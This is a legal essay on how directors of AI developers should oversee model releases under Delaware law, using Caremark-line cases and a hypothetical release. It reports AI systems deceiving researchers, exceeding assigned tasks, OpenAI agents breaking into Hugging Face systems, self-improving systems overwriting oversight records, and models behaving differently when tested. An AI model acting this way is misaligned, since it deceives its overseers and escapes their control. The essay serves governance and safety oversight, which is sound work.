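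In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar's summary of a Wall Street Journal report (*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, 2026). OpenAI told Ha that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The news came a day before the company's annual developer conference (AFP, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

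It is not publicly clear who made the decision. Altman may have accepted a recommendation from the advisory group, or the Safety and Security Committee may have insisted. An outsider judging OpenAI's board would want to know which. If Altman decided, the episode is evidence of management's caution but provides little evidence of whether the committee can restrain a chief executive who wants to launch.

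Two months later, on November 30, Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in an essay, and news reports described the delay differently. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the stage when a model learns from an enormous amount of data, for its next model. The start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Both reports could be accurate, but the passage Rojas quotes is about training rather than release.

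Rojas adds that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to projects that include alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January.

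The board's role is unclear here too. Anthropic's policy lets the company pause whenever it sees fit and does not require the board to approve a pause. The directors may have voted on this pause, or Amodei may just have told them about it. If he ordered it alone, he can also end it alone, unless the board has said otherwise.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share price rose on news of the pause. One market reaction is weak evidence of a delay's long-run cost, but a board should still be sceptical if management claims that stockholders will punish any delay.

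### What section 365 requires of a public benefit corporation

Section 365 of the Delaware statute requires the boards of OpenAI Group and Anthropic to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people affected and the stated public benefit. The people affected cannot enforce this requirement, because Section 365(b) provides that directors owe them no duty on account of these interests, and only stockholders with large enough holdings can sue over the balance. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the public benefit corporation form permits directors to balance these interests without making them directly accountable to anyone but stockholders, and gives this as a reason for creating the trust.

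Section 365(b) also treats directors who make a balancing decision as having met their duties if the decision was "informed and disinterested" and at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director interested in the outcome; if it did, few directors of an AI company would qualify for this protection.

For a model release, the relevant requirement is that directors be informed, because they cannot balance an interest they know nothing about. If they must weigh the interests of people whom a model could injure, then the likelihood and severity of the injuries are relevant to the decision, and for a serious danger they are surely important enough that a director would want to know them before deciding. *Brehm* defined a material fact as one that is relevant and important in this way. On this reasoning, harm to outsiders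 is material information at a public benefit corporation even if the company would never have to pay for it.

The companies' charters strengthen the case for giving boards evidence about harm. A dangerous release by Anthropic would injure people and also undermine the company's stated public benefit. OpenAI went further so that the attorneys general would allow its restructuring. On questions of safety and security, its directors must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. When they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, they must therefore consider mostly evidence about harm, and the revenue lost by waiting is arguably irrelevant.

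No Delaware court appears to have decided how much directors must know to be "informed" under section 365. A court might apply the gross negligence standard, in which case a board with a rough idea of the dangers would pass, as Disney's committee did with a rough idea of Ovitz's severance.

The statute also lets directors decide how much weight to give each interest. They could read a frank account of a release's risks and still decide that the benefits are greater. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. This is a good reason to doubt that section 365 will change many decisions, but directors still need the facts to use their leeway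 sensibly.

The standard of conduct requires directors to learn about harm, but the consequences of falling short are mild. Under section 365(c), if directors have no conflict of interest, their failure to balance interests is not bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter makes it so. An exculpation clause would therefore usually cover it.

Section 365 is addressed to the board, but chief executives often make the release decision. A board probably does not meet the requirement if it hands releases to an officer and never asks that officer to weigh the interests of the people affected, though no court has considered the question. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring each risk report to explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

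### Ordinary corporations after McRitchie v. Zuckerberg

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are ordinary corporations, so their directors have no balancing duty under section 365. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a claim against Meta's directors failed even though it concerned stockholders' own money, invested in the rest of their portfolios. A claim that directors should have informed themselves about harm to the public, rather than to stockholders, would presumably fail too.

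Harm to outsiders matters to directors of an ordinary corporation only if it could also hurt the company, so they differ most from directors of a public benefit corporation over harms that nobody can trace. Suppose a model would help thousands of small-time fraudsters write better emails, and no victim could show that the model was involved. A director of an ordinary corporation might reasonably treat this as minor, while a director of a public benefit corporation would have to weigh it. The difference almost disappears for the worst dangers. A developer whose model helped someone start an epidemic would probably not survive the consequences, so either kind of board would want to know how likely that was.

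Ordinary directors also have more freedom over a release than over a sale of the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told ABC News that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's very high offer just because they thought he was the wrong owner. That constraint is tightest when a company is for sale, and a public benefit charter is meant to loosen it. But courts generally let even an ordinary board give up a quarter's revenue for a rational long-term reason, so Meta's directors could delay a profitable model because it seemed dangerous, provided they connected the danger to Meta's future.

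### What changes for the sample release

The company in the sample release is a public benefit corporation, and its board has kept the decision on whether to release the model. Its slides mostly cover whether the safeguards hold, and they omit who would be harmed, and how badly, if someone bypassed them. The directors cannot balance those people's interests using a count of failed attempts to bypass the safeguards, so they should also ask what the model could do for someone who succeeded.

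They also have no estimate of what a delay would cost. Sharma recommends that before a board approves a launch, the chief financial officer work out how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, customer commitments, cash and pay. The sample board could ask for the same estimate for a ten-day delay, which should not take long to prepare. If the cost were small, the case for voting now would be weak.

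The directors should ask management why the rival's launch matters. Management may only be worried that the company will lose customers if it comes second. But it may also be arguing that the release is acceptable because the rival's model will soon offer the same dangerous help, which is a marginal-risk argument. In that case, the directors would need evidence about the rival's model and its safeguards, and under a policy like Anthropic's they could not leave the decision to the officers.

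If the chief executive had instead approved the launch and sent the directors the same twelve slides the next morning, they would have known just as much about the model, but a court would have no decision of theirs to review under the duty of care. The two written objections would still be in someone's files. A stockholder would have to ask whether the directors had set up any way for such objections to reach them before the launch.

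## The board's duty to set up and heed safety reporting

If the chief executive alone approves a launch, a stockholder who wants to hold the directors responsible usually has to claim that they breached their duty of oversight, and such claims rarely succeed.

### Caremark and Stone v. Ritter

Caremark International, a health care company, paid about $250 million in the 1990s over accusations that it had illegally paid doctors to refer patients. Its stockholders sued the directors for failing to stop the payments to doctors, and the two sides reached a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. In 1996 William Allen, then head of the Court of Chancery, approved the settlement because he thought the stockholders' claims were weak.

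Allen also explained that directors must satisfy themselves in good faith that the company's reporting system will bring them the right information in time. The system's level of detail is a matter of business judgment, and only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight shows a lack of good faith. He called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

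The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the *Caremark* approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). It held that directors can breach their duty by having no reporting system, or by having one and consciously failing to monitor it, for instance by ignoring red flags. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that paid $50 million after its employees failed to file reports required by a federal law against money laundering. The directors won because they had approved policies, put staff in charge of them and received periodic reports, so the employees' failure did not prove that the directors had made no effort to oversee compliance.

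Both kinds of failure require bad faith, which here means that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The obligation therefore falls under the duty of loyalty. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) of the Delaware Supreme Court explained that a board must make a "good faith effort to exercise its duty of care" and is disloyal if it makes none, even if the directors gain nothing.

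Trans Union's directors, by contrast, were careless about checking the price but did not knowingly neglect their job.

Even recklessness is not enough to show bad faith. In *Marchner v. Riley*, a Court of Chancery ruling about a failed investment, Will (2026) considered a claim that directors had "willfully or recklessly" allowed misleading public statements, and held that it did not show disloyalty because recklessness concerns the duty of care. Directors could therefore be grossly negligent in approving a model without breaching the duty of oversight.

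### Blue Bell's ice cream

*Marchand* concerned Blue Bell, a Texas company that made little besides ice cream. In early 2015 its products spread listeria bacteria. Eight people in two states fell ill, and three died. Blue Bell recalled everything it sold, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted its stockholders.

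Managers had received warnings for years, but according to the complaint, none of them reached the board. Federal inspectors saw condensation dripping into cartons at the Texas plant in 2009 and found another drip and nine other violations in 2010. Tests for listeria came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014.

The minutes supported that allegation. The directors met in January 2014, five days after a laboratory confirmed a positive result, and the minutes do not mention it. They discussed food safety only once before the recalls began, in September, when an executive told them that an outside sanitation audit "went well". In February 2015 they met six days after Texas officials reported listeria in Blue Bell's products, and again did not discuss it. Four days later the company began its first recall. The board left the response to management, and in March it passed a resolution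 supporting the chief executive and staff.

The Court of Chancery dismissed the case. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, an outside laboratory and regular government inspections, and its executives reported to the board on operations. The judge thought the stockholder's real complaint was that this system had worked badly, which is not enough to sustain the case.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed because everything on that list was part of management's work. The board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to report to the board about it. Following food regulations showed only that managers had met routine requirements, which are not usually directed at a board. The directors replied that management did talk to them about operations, but Strine pointed out that managers probably do so at every board meeting of every company, so the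 duty would mean nothing if that were enough.

Blue Bell's directors heard about the good audit but not the positive listeria tests. This can happen without anyone planning it, because managers who choose what to report tend to pass on good news and hold back bad news until they have fixed the problem.

### Boeing's airliners

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Stockholders sued, and in *In re Boeing* (2021) the Court of Chancery let most of their case proceed. Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank, writes in a June 2026 article on AI and oversight that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and received no regular safety reports. Its audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks, and managers decided when to tell the directors about safety.

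The court also accepted the claim that the directors had ignored red flags. These included media reports about the crashes, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's note *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021). After the first crash, the board treated it largely as a public relations and litigation problem and did not closely examine whether the airplane was safe to fly. The court also referred to allegations of a misplaced focus on rapid production, according to JD Supra.

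The directors agreed to settle for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to set up an ombudsperson programme for employees with safety concerns. These changes gave the board a better chance of hearing about safety problems.

Both rulings came before trial, when a court has to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true. Blue Bell's case ended in a settlement. No court found that either company's directors had acted in bad faith.

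### What an adequate system contains

Strine observed that plaintiffs usually lose when the board had a relevant committee, a rule requiring regular reports on the risk, or outside monitors. In 2015, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against General Motors' directors over faulty ignition switches that had killed people, because the company had a system for reporting risks to the board. The stockholders had argued only that the system should have been better. A board that wants to learn about dangers in time needs more than this minimum, and the two safety cases suggest what to add.

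The board should make a committee responsible for the specific danger. An audit committee was enough in *Marchner*, where the company was a financial firm with mainly financial risks, but not at Boeing. The committee must also actively oversee that danger. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), about a maker of electric vehicle parts, the audit committee had not followed up years of warnings from auditors. The Court of Chancery refused to accept as a defence what Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* calls the "trappings of oversight".

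The board should also review safety on a fixed schedule. Strine gives quarterly or twice-yearly reviews as examples. But a developer can finish training a model and start using it internally between two quarterly meetings, so the company should also have a rule on what managers must report before the next one. The rule could require them to tell the committee within two days if a model gets out of its test environment, someone steals the weights, a tester defeats a safeguard against biological weapons, or the company departs from its own safety framework.

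The rule should be specific enough that an officer trying to meet a launch date does not have to judge whether the news is important. But it can only work if someone notices the event, and OpenAI was slow to notice its own models' attack on Hugging Face.

The minutes should then show that the directors discussed what they received. Stockholders can demand certain company records before they sue, and after *Boeing* the law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) advised boards to document their safety oversight in a form the company can hand over. If the minutes don't mention a discussion, courts may infer that none took place. A vague entry is little better, such as the one in Blue Bell's April 2014 minutes that the operations of two plants "were discussed briefly". Useful minutes would note what the directors asked, what answer they got and what they told management to do.

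Judging by Anthropic's published procedures, its directors could probably defeat a claim that they had no safety reporting system, since they have a committee that covers safety and receive regular risk reports. Officers approve these reports first, which is a real weakness, but Will held that flaws in a system do not show that directors failed to set one up. OpenAI's position depends more on how much the nonprofit's committee tells the company's board.

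### Is catastrophic harm a mission-critical risk for an AI developer?

Strine called food safety "essential and mission critical" for Blue Bell. The company sold one kind of product, and people would buy it only if they trusted it not to make them ill. Food safety was also the company's main legal obligation to its customers. Commentators have since used "mission-critical" for any risk so central to a company that the board itself must monitor it.

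OpenAI and Anthropic resemble Blue Bell in some ways. Nearly all their business depends on a small family of models, and they could lose customers, permission to operate or the whole company if one of those models helped cause a mass killing. Under their own safety frameworks, the risk of catastrophic harm could require them to hold a model back. Their directors would therefore find it hard to argue in court that the danger was peripheral to the business.

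The court in *Boeing* treated airplane safety as mission-critical even though fatal crashes are very rare. That makes it hard to argue that catastrophic misuse is not a central risk for AI developers, even though they can sell a product for years without anyone using it to make a weapon. Food safety, by contrast, was a condition of every carton Blue Bell sold. Listeria was also a familiar hazard with an established test. Directors of an AI developer have less reliable measurements, which may excuse mistakes about the danger but not a failure to ask about it.

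Diversified companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have a better defence, though not a complete one. Stanford Law School argues that a risk can be mission-critical even if the company has more than one product. Boeing, for example, also builds military aircraft and spacecraft. In *Teamsters v. Chou* (2020), the Court of Chancery allowed a claim to proceed over an illegal cancer-drug business that the distributor AmerisourceBergen ran through a subsidiary. A court could reach the same result for an AI unit inside a larger company, particularly if the company puts its models into most of its products.

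The case for this duty is probably stronger for loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, than for misuse. In *Marchner*, the fraud took place at an outside investment firm, and Will held that directors have no duty to monitor another company's internal compliance. Developers might likewise argue that their directors have no duty to monitor a terrorist's crimes.

The comparison has limits, because the bank in *Marchner* had only invested alongside the person accused of the fraud, while a developer supplies the tool and designs its safeguards. Directors could oversee whether those safeguards work, even if they could not oversee every user. When the company's own agents break into someone else's systems, as OpenAI's did, the directors can hardly say the problem lay outside the company.

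### The business-risk objection

The argument so far suggests that a developer's board must monitor catastrophic risk. The main objection is that Delaware courts have mostly enforced this duty when directors neglected the company's legal obligations, and have usually ruled for directors who neglected a business risk, even an enormous one.

In *In re Citigroup* (2009), stockholders sued the bank's directors over billions of dollars in subprime mortgage losses, alleging that the board had ignored signs of trouble in the housing market. Chancellor Chandler dismissed the oversight claim. He reasoned that monitoring business risk is "fundamentally different" from monitoring for illegal conduct, and that holding directors liable for misjudging business risk would leave little of the business judgment rule.

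SolarWinds is a closer comparison for an AI developer. Many organisations used its software to manage their networks. Attackers corrupted one of its updates and used it to get into customers' systems, including those of several US federal agencies. Security was central to the company's business, but according to the complaint the full board had not discussed it in more than two years. The Court of Chancery still dismissed the stockholders' claim against the directors in 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed. The stockholders had not shown that the company broke any cybersecurity law or that the directors acted in bad faith, and board committees had at least been responsible for the subject.

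*Marchner* is the most recent of these rulings and probably the least helpful to a stockholder. B. Riley Financial, an investment bank, had helped buy out a company run by Brian Kahn. A fraud case at an investment firm then implicated Kahn, and B. Riley wrote off about $490 million. A stockholder said B. Riley's directors had ignored falling forecasts, downgraded debt and weak collateral.

Will ruled that these were ordinary business risks, not red flags of unlawful behaviour. The stockholder had to show that the directors actually knew of misconduct and consciously did nothing, not just that they should have known more. But when evidence of the fraud emerged, the directors hired two law firms, one after the other, to investigate whether B. Riley was involved.

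A board's lawyers could put a dangerous model in the same category, arguing that if no law forbids the release, the danger is one more risk for directors to weigh against revenue. That would be a strong defence against a claim that directors ignored warnings, but it seems weaker if the board had no reporting on the danger at all. Strine listed operational viability and financial performance alongside legal compliance among the things directors must monitor, and Will also mentions "material corporate risks" in discussing whether a reporting system exists. But the opening of Will's opinion limits oversight claims to cases with evidence of lawbreaking within the company. The Delaware Supreme Court would have to resolve this tension, and until it does, a stockholder would be in a much better position if they could cite a statute the company broke.

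### How AI safety statutes could change the argument

California's SB 53 is such a statute. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it requires the large developers among them to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it and report certain incidents. Stanford Law School points out that it also covers risks from using a model inside the company, so obligations can arise before the public launch. An internal report that the company has broken these rules looks much more like a food safety warning than a debt downgrade.

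Suppose a company's published framework requires a model to pass a particular test before release, and the directors learn that the model failed but let the launch go ahead anyway. A stockholder could argue that they were disloyal because they knowingly allowed the company to break the law. But if the framework does not mention the danger, the directors can again call it a business risk.

Each developer writes its own framework and has an unfortunate incentive to promise little in it, because its stockholders can then point to fewer legal duties.

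A breach of SB 53 would not prove that directors breached their duty of oversight. AmSouth broke federal law and paid penalties, but its directors still won in court. Directors also cannot rely on the company's having filed the required reports. Blue Bell's managers were meeting some of their regulatory requirements while the board heard nothing. Someone has to tell the directors what the statute requires and whether the company is complying.

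### Where recent legal writing goes beyond the cases

*The Ungovernable Machine* applies the duty to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes the code or training methods that produce its successors. Its argument covers systems whose improvements last, build on each other and get little human review. Such a system could overwrite the records that managers need to understand it, leaving them with nothing reliable to report. Stanford Law School therefore recommends that boards require permanent logs and human approval of important changes. This sensible advice follows from Allen's requirement that information reach the board in time.

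The legal conclusion is less certain. The article acknowledges that no court has held the safety of self-improving AI to be mission-critical. It also argues that bad faith is easier to analyse when a company saves money on monitoring, because the saving is a deliberate choice. But courts usually leave this kind of spending decision to directors, and a manager's decision to save money does not show what the board knew. The article more convincingly says that the case changes if directors go ahead without adequate controls after someone warns them that a design would make the system impossible to monitor.

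Stanford Law School advises a company's general counsel to present AI safety to the board as a matter of compliance and safety rather than business risk. Presenting it this way should get the directors' attention. It also makes them easier to sue if they then do nothing, so some lawyers may be reluctant to follow the advice.

The article adds that directors whose lawyer never told them about SB 53 have a governance problem but not a bad-faith problem. That seems too lenient after *Marchand*. Nobody had told Blue Bell's directors about the listeria either, but the case against them survived a motion to dismiss because they had apparently made no effort to find out.

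Meson goes further and calls any decision to deploy or build AI "a Caremark event". He believes directors' exposure can begin before the company switches the tool on. The cases do not support this as a general rule. They concern long neglect of a central risk, usually after a disaster has cost the company money, and many AI tools are neither central nor especially dangerous. Meson accepts that the answer depends on the company, which fits the cases better than his general claim does. For a frontier developer, he is probably right that reporting should be in place before a model is in use.

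Matera argues in *Algorithmic Oversight* that when companies use AI to monitor themselves, the standard for directors stays the same and only the evidence of good faith changes. AI developers do this when they use one model to watch another for misbehaviour. If the monitor misses something, directors cannot have consciously ignored a warning that never appeared. But they may receive signs that the monitor itself is failing, such as an alert rate that stays oddly flat or outside complaints that do not match its results. Treating those signs as red flags is a modest extension of the case law, and useful for a board whose slides report no incidents.

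### Red flags in the sample release

The board in the sample release has at least discussed safety, which Blue Bell's board almost never did. The twelve slides do not show whether it has a reporting system. If a committee reviews model risks on a schedule and managers must report specified events, the claim that no system exists would fail. If the directors are hearing about biological weapons for the first time, and only because management chose to mention them, their position is uncomfortably close to that of Blue Bell's directors. They could improve it at this meeting by assigning the subject to a committee and adopting an escalation rule.

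A court would probably not regard the 300 failed attempts as a red flag, because they look like good news, as did the audit that "went well". The outside evaluator's short visit would probably not be enough by itself either, because it suggests an imperfect check rather than unlawful conduct. The visit would matter more if the company's published framework promised outside testing of the final version. The directors would then have evidence that the company was about to break that promise, and possibly violate SB 53, by launching.

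The two written objections could be the most serious warning, depending on their content and whether the directors know it. An objection that the safeguards fail against a trained biologist would be a red flag in the ordinary sense, though the board's lawyers could still call it a business risk. The stockholder would have a much stronger claim if a reviewer wrote that the launch would violate the safety framework and the directors read this but approved the launch without asking for an explanation.

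The directors know only that the objections exist. Under *Marchner*, they are not liable merely because they should have found out more. But deliberately refusing to read a known objection in order to deny knowing its contents is worse than overlooking it. If these directors did that, a stockholder could argue that they were "disabling themselves from being informed," in the words of *Stone*. The directors can avoid that argument by reading two documents, though it would be far from certain to succeed on the basis of a single refusal.

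The duty continues after the launch. If a newspaper reports two weeks later that users have got around the biological safeguards, *Boeing* suggests that the directors should themselves ask whether the report is true, what the model revealed and whether to restrict the model, rather than leave the matter to the press office. Courts do not usually treat a slow response or the wrong remedy as bad faith, so even an imperfect response would protect the directors much better than no response.

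## Which evaluations the board needs, and when it may rely on them

Directors can read two written objections for themselves, but they have to rely on others to rerun 300 attacks on a model's safeguards or judge whether the attackers were skilled. Delaware law protects directors who rely on others in good faith, and its conditions for that protection suggest most of what a board should ask its evaluators.

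### What section 141(e) protects

Under subsection (e) of the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, directors are "fully protected in relying in good faith" on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. They can also rely on an outsider if they reasonably believe the subject is within the outsider's expertise and if the company chose that outsider with reasonable care. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) calls good faith the most important and trickiest of these conditions.

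The statute's wording has some odd results for an AI developer. The conditions about expertise and selection apply only to outsiders, so directors have fewer conditions to meet when they rely on the staff who built the model than when they rely on an independent evaluator. The statute also protects only directors, so a chief executive who approves a release as an officer would probably have to defend the decision under the ordinary duty of care. Because the Safety and Security Committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit, the company's directors would have to treat the committee as an outside expert.

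Directors may also rely on a report only for what it actually says. Trans Union's directors claimed this protection for relying on Van Gorkom's 20-minute talk. The majority rejected the claim, partly because he had not read the agreement he was describing, and held that a report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". If engineers report that 300 attacks failed, a director can safely rely on them for that, but not for the further conclusion that the model is safe to release, which the engineers may never have drawn.

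### Six ways to lose the protection

In *Brehm v. Eisner*, Chief Justice Veasey considered the Disney board's reliance on its pay consultant, Graef Crystal. After Ovitz left, Crystal told reporters he wished someone had added up the cost of dismissing Ovitz early. The court gave this no weight, because an expert's hindsight does not show that the directors were wrong to trust him at the time. Similarly, a board's reliance on an evaluator is not improper merely because the evaluator regrets, after a launch, that it skipped a test.

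A stockholder must allege specific facts to defeat the defence. Veasey gave six examples of what those facts could show, and each suggests a question for directors to ask about an evaluator.

| What the stockholder could show | What the directors should ask |
|---|---|
| The directors did not in fact rely on the expert | Did we learn what the evaluator found, or only that an evaluation took place? |
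| They did not rely in good faith | Do we know of a reason to doubt the result? |
| They did not reasonably believe the advice was within the expert's competence | Has this evaluator done serious work on this particular danger? |
| The company chose the expert carelessly, and the directors were responsible | Who chose the evaluator, and whom else did they consider? |
| The board ignored something so obvious, material and available that this was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised | What did nobody test? |
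| The decision was so unconscionable as to be waste or fraud | Could any sensible board release the model on these results? |

The question about competence has to be asked separately for each subject, because an organisation can be very good at measuring how well a model writes software and have nobody who could judge a recipe for growing a virus. The question about what nobody tested is probably the most useful for a board, since directors cannot answer it by relying on an expert's reputation. If the evaluator's contract covered only hacking, a favourable report would not excuse directors who never asked about biological weapons.

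### Advisers with something to gain

Veasey's list does not include conflicts of interest, but he introduced it with "for example", and a known conflict could bear on both good faith and careful selection. The leading case on advisers' conflicts involves Rural/Metro, an ambulance company. A committee of its board hired the investment bank RBC in December 2010. The parent of Rural's main national competitor was also attracting buyers, and RBC hoped to earn fees by financing them. Leading a sale of Rural would help RBC win that work, so it ran Rural's auction at the same time as the competitor's. RBC did not tell the board how this arrangement served its own interests.

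In *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Joanna Jervis* (Valihura, 2015), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling against the bank. The parallel timing had made it harder for other bidders to offer more. The court accepted that an adviser with no hidden stake might reasonably have recommended the same timing, but it was more sceptical of the choice because RBC had one. RBC owed about $76 million. Although the directors had already agreed to settle for $6.6 million, the court found that they had breached their duty of care by supervising the sale so passively. It repeated an earlier holding that a board relying on experts "may not avoid its active and direct duty of oversight" when selling control of the company.

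The law firm Reed Smith (2015) noted the court's advice that a board should keep a conflicted adviser at arm's length and insist on protections. Micheletti (2016) explains in *Delaware Supreme Court Provides Guidance on Aiding-and-Abetting Liability for Financial Advisors* that an adviser can be liable for helping a board breach its duty of care, but only if the adviser acted knowingly. An evaluator that hid a financial stake from directors might face a similar claim.

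The case supports careful supervision of evaluators, but it does not set the standard for a model release because it involved the sale of a company. Courts review such sales more strictly than ordinary business decisions and ask whether the directors acted reasonably. A board that supervised an evaluator as passively as the directors in that case would have a better chance of defending itself under the gross negligence standard.

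An evaluator's conflict of interest is also likely to be less obvious than a lending fee. An organisation that studies frontier models needs access to the next one, so it may hesitate to embarrass the company that provides that access. Internal testers may own stock whose value depends on the launch. These interests don't make a result false, and a board that excluded everyone who had one would have almost no evaluators left. But directors should know who pays the evaluator, who can edit its report, and whether it could lose access to models for reporting a bad result.

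### Clovis Oncology

Directors can also lose the protection because of what a report plainly shows them. In 2014 Clovis Oncology had no drugs on sale. Its best prospect was Roci, a lung cancer drug in a market worth an estimated $3 billion a year, and AstraZeneca was racing to win approval for a competing drug, Tagrisso.

Before a clinical trial, the company and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agree on a protocol that sets how the company will run the trial and measure success. Clovis chose RECIST, a common standard for cancer trials. The main measure was the response rate, the percentage of patients whose tumours shrank meaningfully. The stockholders who sued alleged that RECIST counts a patient only after a later scan confirms the shrinkage, and that Clovis also counted patients without a confirming scan.

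*In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Slights, 2019) describes what the directors allegedly saw and what the public allegedly heard. The Court of Chancery had to accept these allegations at that stage.

| Date | What the board saw | What the company said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | 58%, which management expected to improve as patients had second and third scans | 58% |
| Autumn 2014 | 63%, partly unconfirmed, beside a confirmed 70% for Tagrisso | "Similar" rates for the two drugs, then 67% for Roci |
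| December 2014 | A forecast of under 60% by mid-March, and perhaps under 50% | The earlier, inflated figures, repeated in the annual report |
| April 2015 | Between 37.1% and 53.3%, depending on the group of patients | 59%, in a medical journal the next day |
| October 2015 | 46%, labelled as a mix of confirmed and unconfirmed | 60%, in early November |

In July 2015 Clovis raised more than $316 million from investors with a prospectus that gave the response rate as 60%. Every director signed it. A week earlier, management had received final trial data showing a rate of 42%. When the FDA insisted on confirmed responses that November, Clovis published a rate of 28% to 34%. Its share price fell by 70%, and the next spring it stopped seeking approval.

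Clovis had a reporting system. A board committee was responsible for compliance with FDA rules, and the directors reviewed detailed trial data at every meeting. Slights still let the oversight claim proceed because the directors had allegedly ignored red flags. They were experts, and one had led early human trials of new drugs. The response rate was the company's most important number, and some of the directors' slides contained the word "unconfirmed".

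The directors also argued that they had relied on management, but this did not get the claim dismissed. Slights thought that, if the allegations were true, what the directors had seen and the pressure from Tagrisso would make that reliance unreasonable. The company disputed the stockholders' reading of RECIST, and the judge left that question for later. He also doubted that the stockholders could easily prove the board's neglect had caused the loss, since the drug might not have worked anyway.

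Clovis's directors had the bad news in their own slides, so they could not say that nobody had told them, as Blue Bell's directors could about the listeria.

### When a developer departs from its own tests

A developer's test plan can work like a clinical trial protocol. Suppose the plan requires biologists to judge whether the model's answers would help someone make a weapon, but the team runs short of time and uses software to grade most of the answers. The directors then see a slide that reads "0 successes in 300 (automated grading)". The words in brackets matter as much as "unconfirmed" did at Clovis, and a director who skips them may later struggle to claim to have relied on the zero in good faith.

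The strength of the comparison depends on where the requirement comes from. The FDA decides whether a drug can be sold, but no regulator approves frontier models in the same way. A stockholder would have a stronger case if the grading rule appeared in a framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow than if it appeared only in the team's own plan.

Slights inferred partly from the directors' expertise that they understood the numbers. A board of bankers and diplomats might therefore find it easier to claim that it had not understood them. That would be a poor reason to keep AI scientists off the board, because they are more likely to notice the problem before the launch. A simpler protection is a one-page list in the board packet of every departure from the test plan, with who approved it and whether it could have changed the result.

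### What the board should see

Directors need to know what the model could do without safeguards, how well the safeguards work, and how the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. They also need to know how much of that evidence applies to the version the company will release.

**Dangerous-capability tests** measure how much the model could help someone cause serious harm. Testers should run them on a version that does not refuse, because refusals can hide an ability that a determined user would later bring out. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) received such a version, called "railfree", along with the final model when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

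A high score on a test for a dangerous skill shows that the model has it, but a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks it unless the testers tried hard to draw it out. An afternoon of simple questions cannot rule the skill out. Directors should therefore ask how long the testers worked, what tools they gave the model, and whether they trained it further to bring out its full ability.

**Safeguard tests** examine the model with its protections on, as customers will use it. How much a good result shows again depends on the testers' time and access. Attackers who know how the filters work and can adapt after each failure test the safeguards harder than attackers who submit a prepared list of questions.

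**Tests of the model's own tendencies** check for behaviour such as deceiving users or going beyond an assigned task. Results like these led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Such results are the most likely to be unreliable if the model can tell it is being tested.

The **results for the version to be shipped** may differ from earlier ones because developers keep training and adjusting a model until late in the process. The packet should therefore list what changed after each important test and which tests the staff repeated.

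A board should ask for evidence before the final version of a model is ready. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model by its own staff. The board still needs tests of the final version, because that is the one people will use, but to assess the risk of losing control of a model it also needs results from training and internal use.

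For all of these tests, the company should decide what counts as failure before it sees the results. Otherwise, managers who want to launch can look at a worrying score and decide that it is acceptable. Ideally, the directors would approve the most important thresholds months before the vote and hear about any later changes. Evidence often justifies a new threshold, but the directors should discuss a change at length if it is made the week after a model failed the old one.

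### What 300 failed attacks show

In the sample release, none of 300 attempts to defeat the biological safeguards succeeded. Attackers may still have a low success rate that 300 attempts were too few to reveal.

If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence, which is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a good approximation, here 1%.

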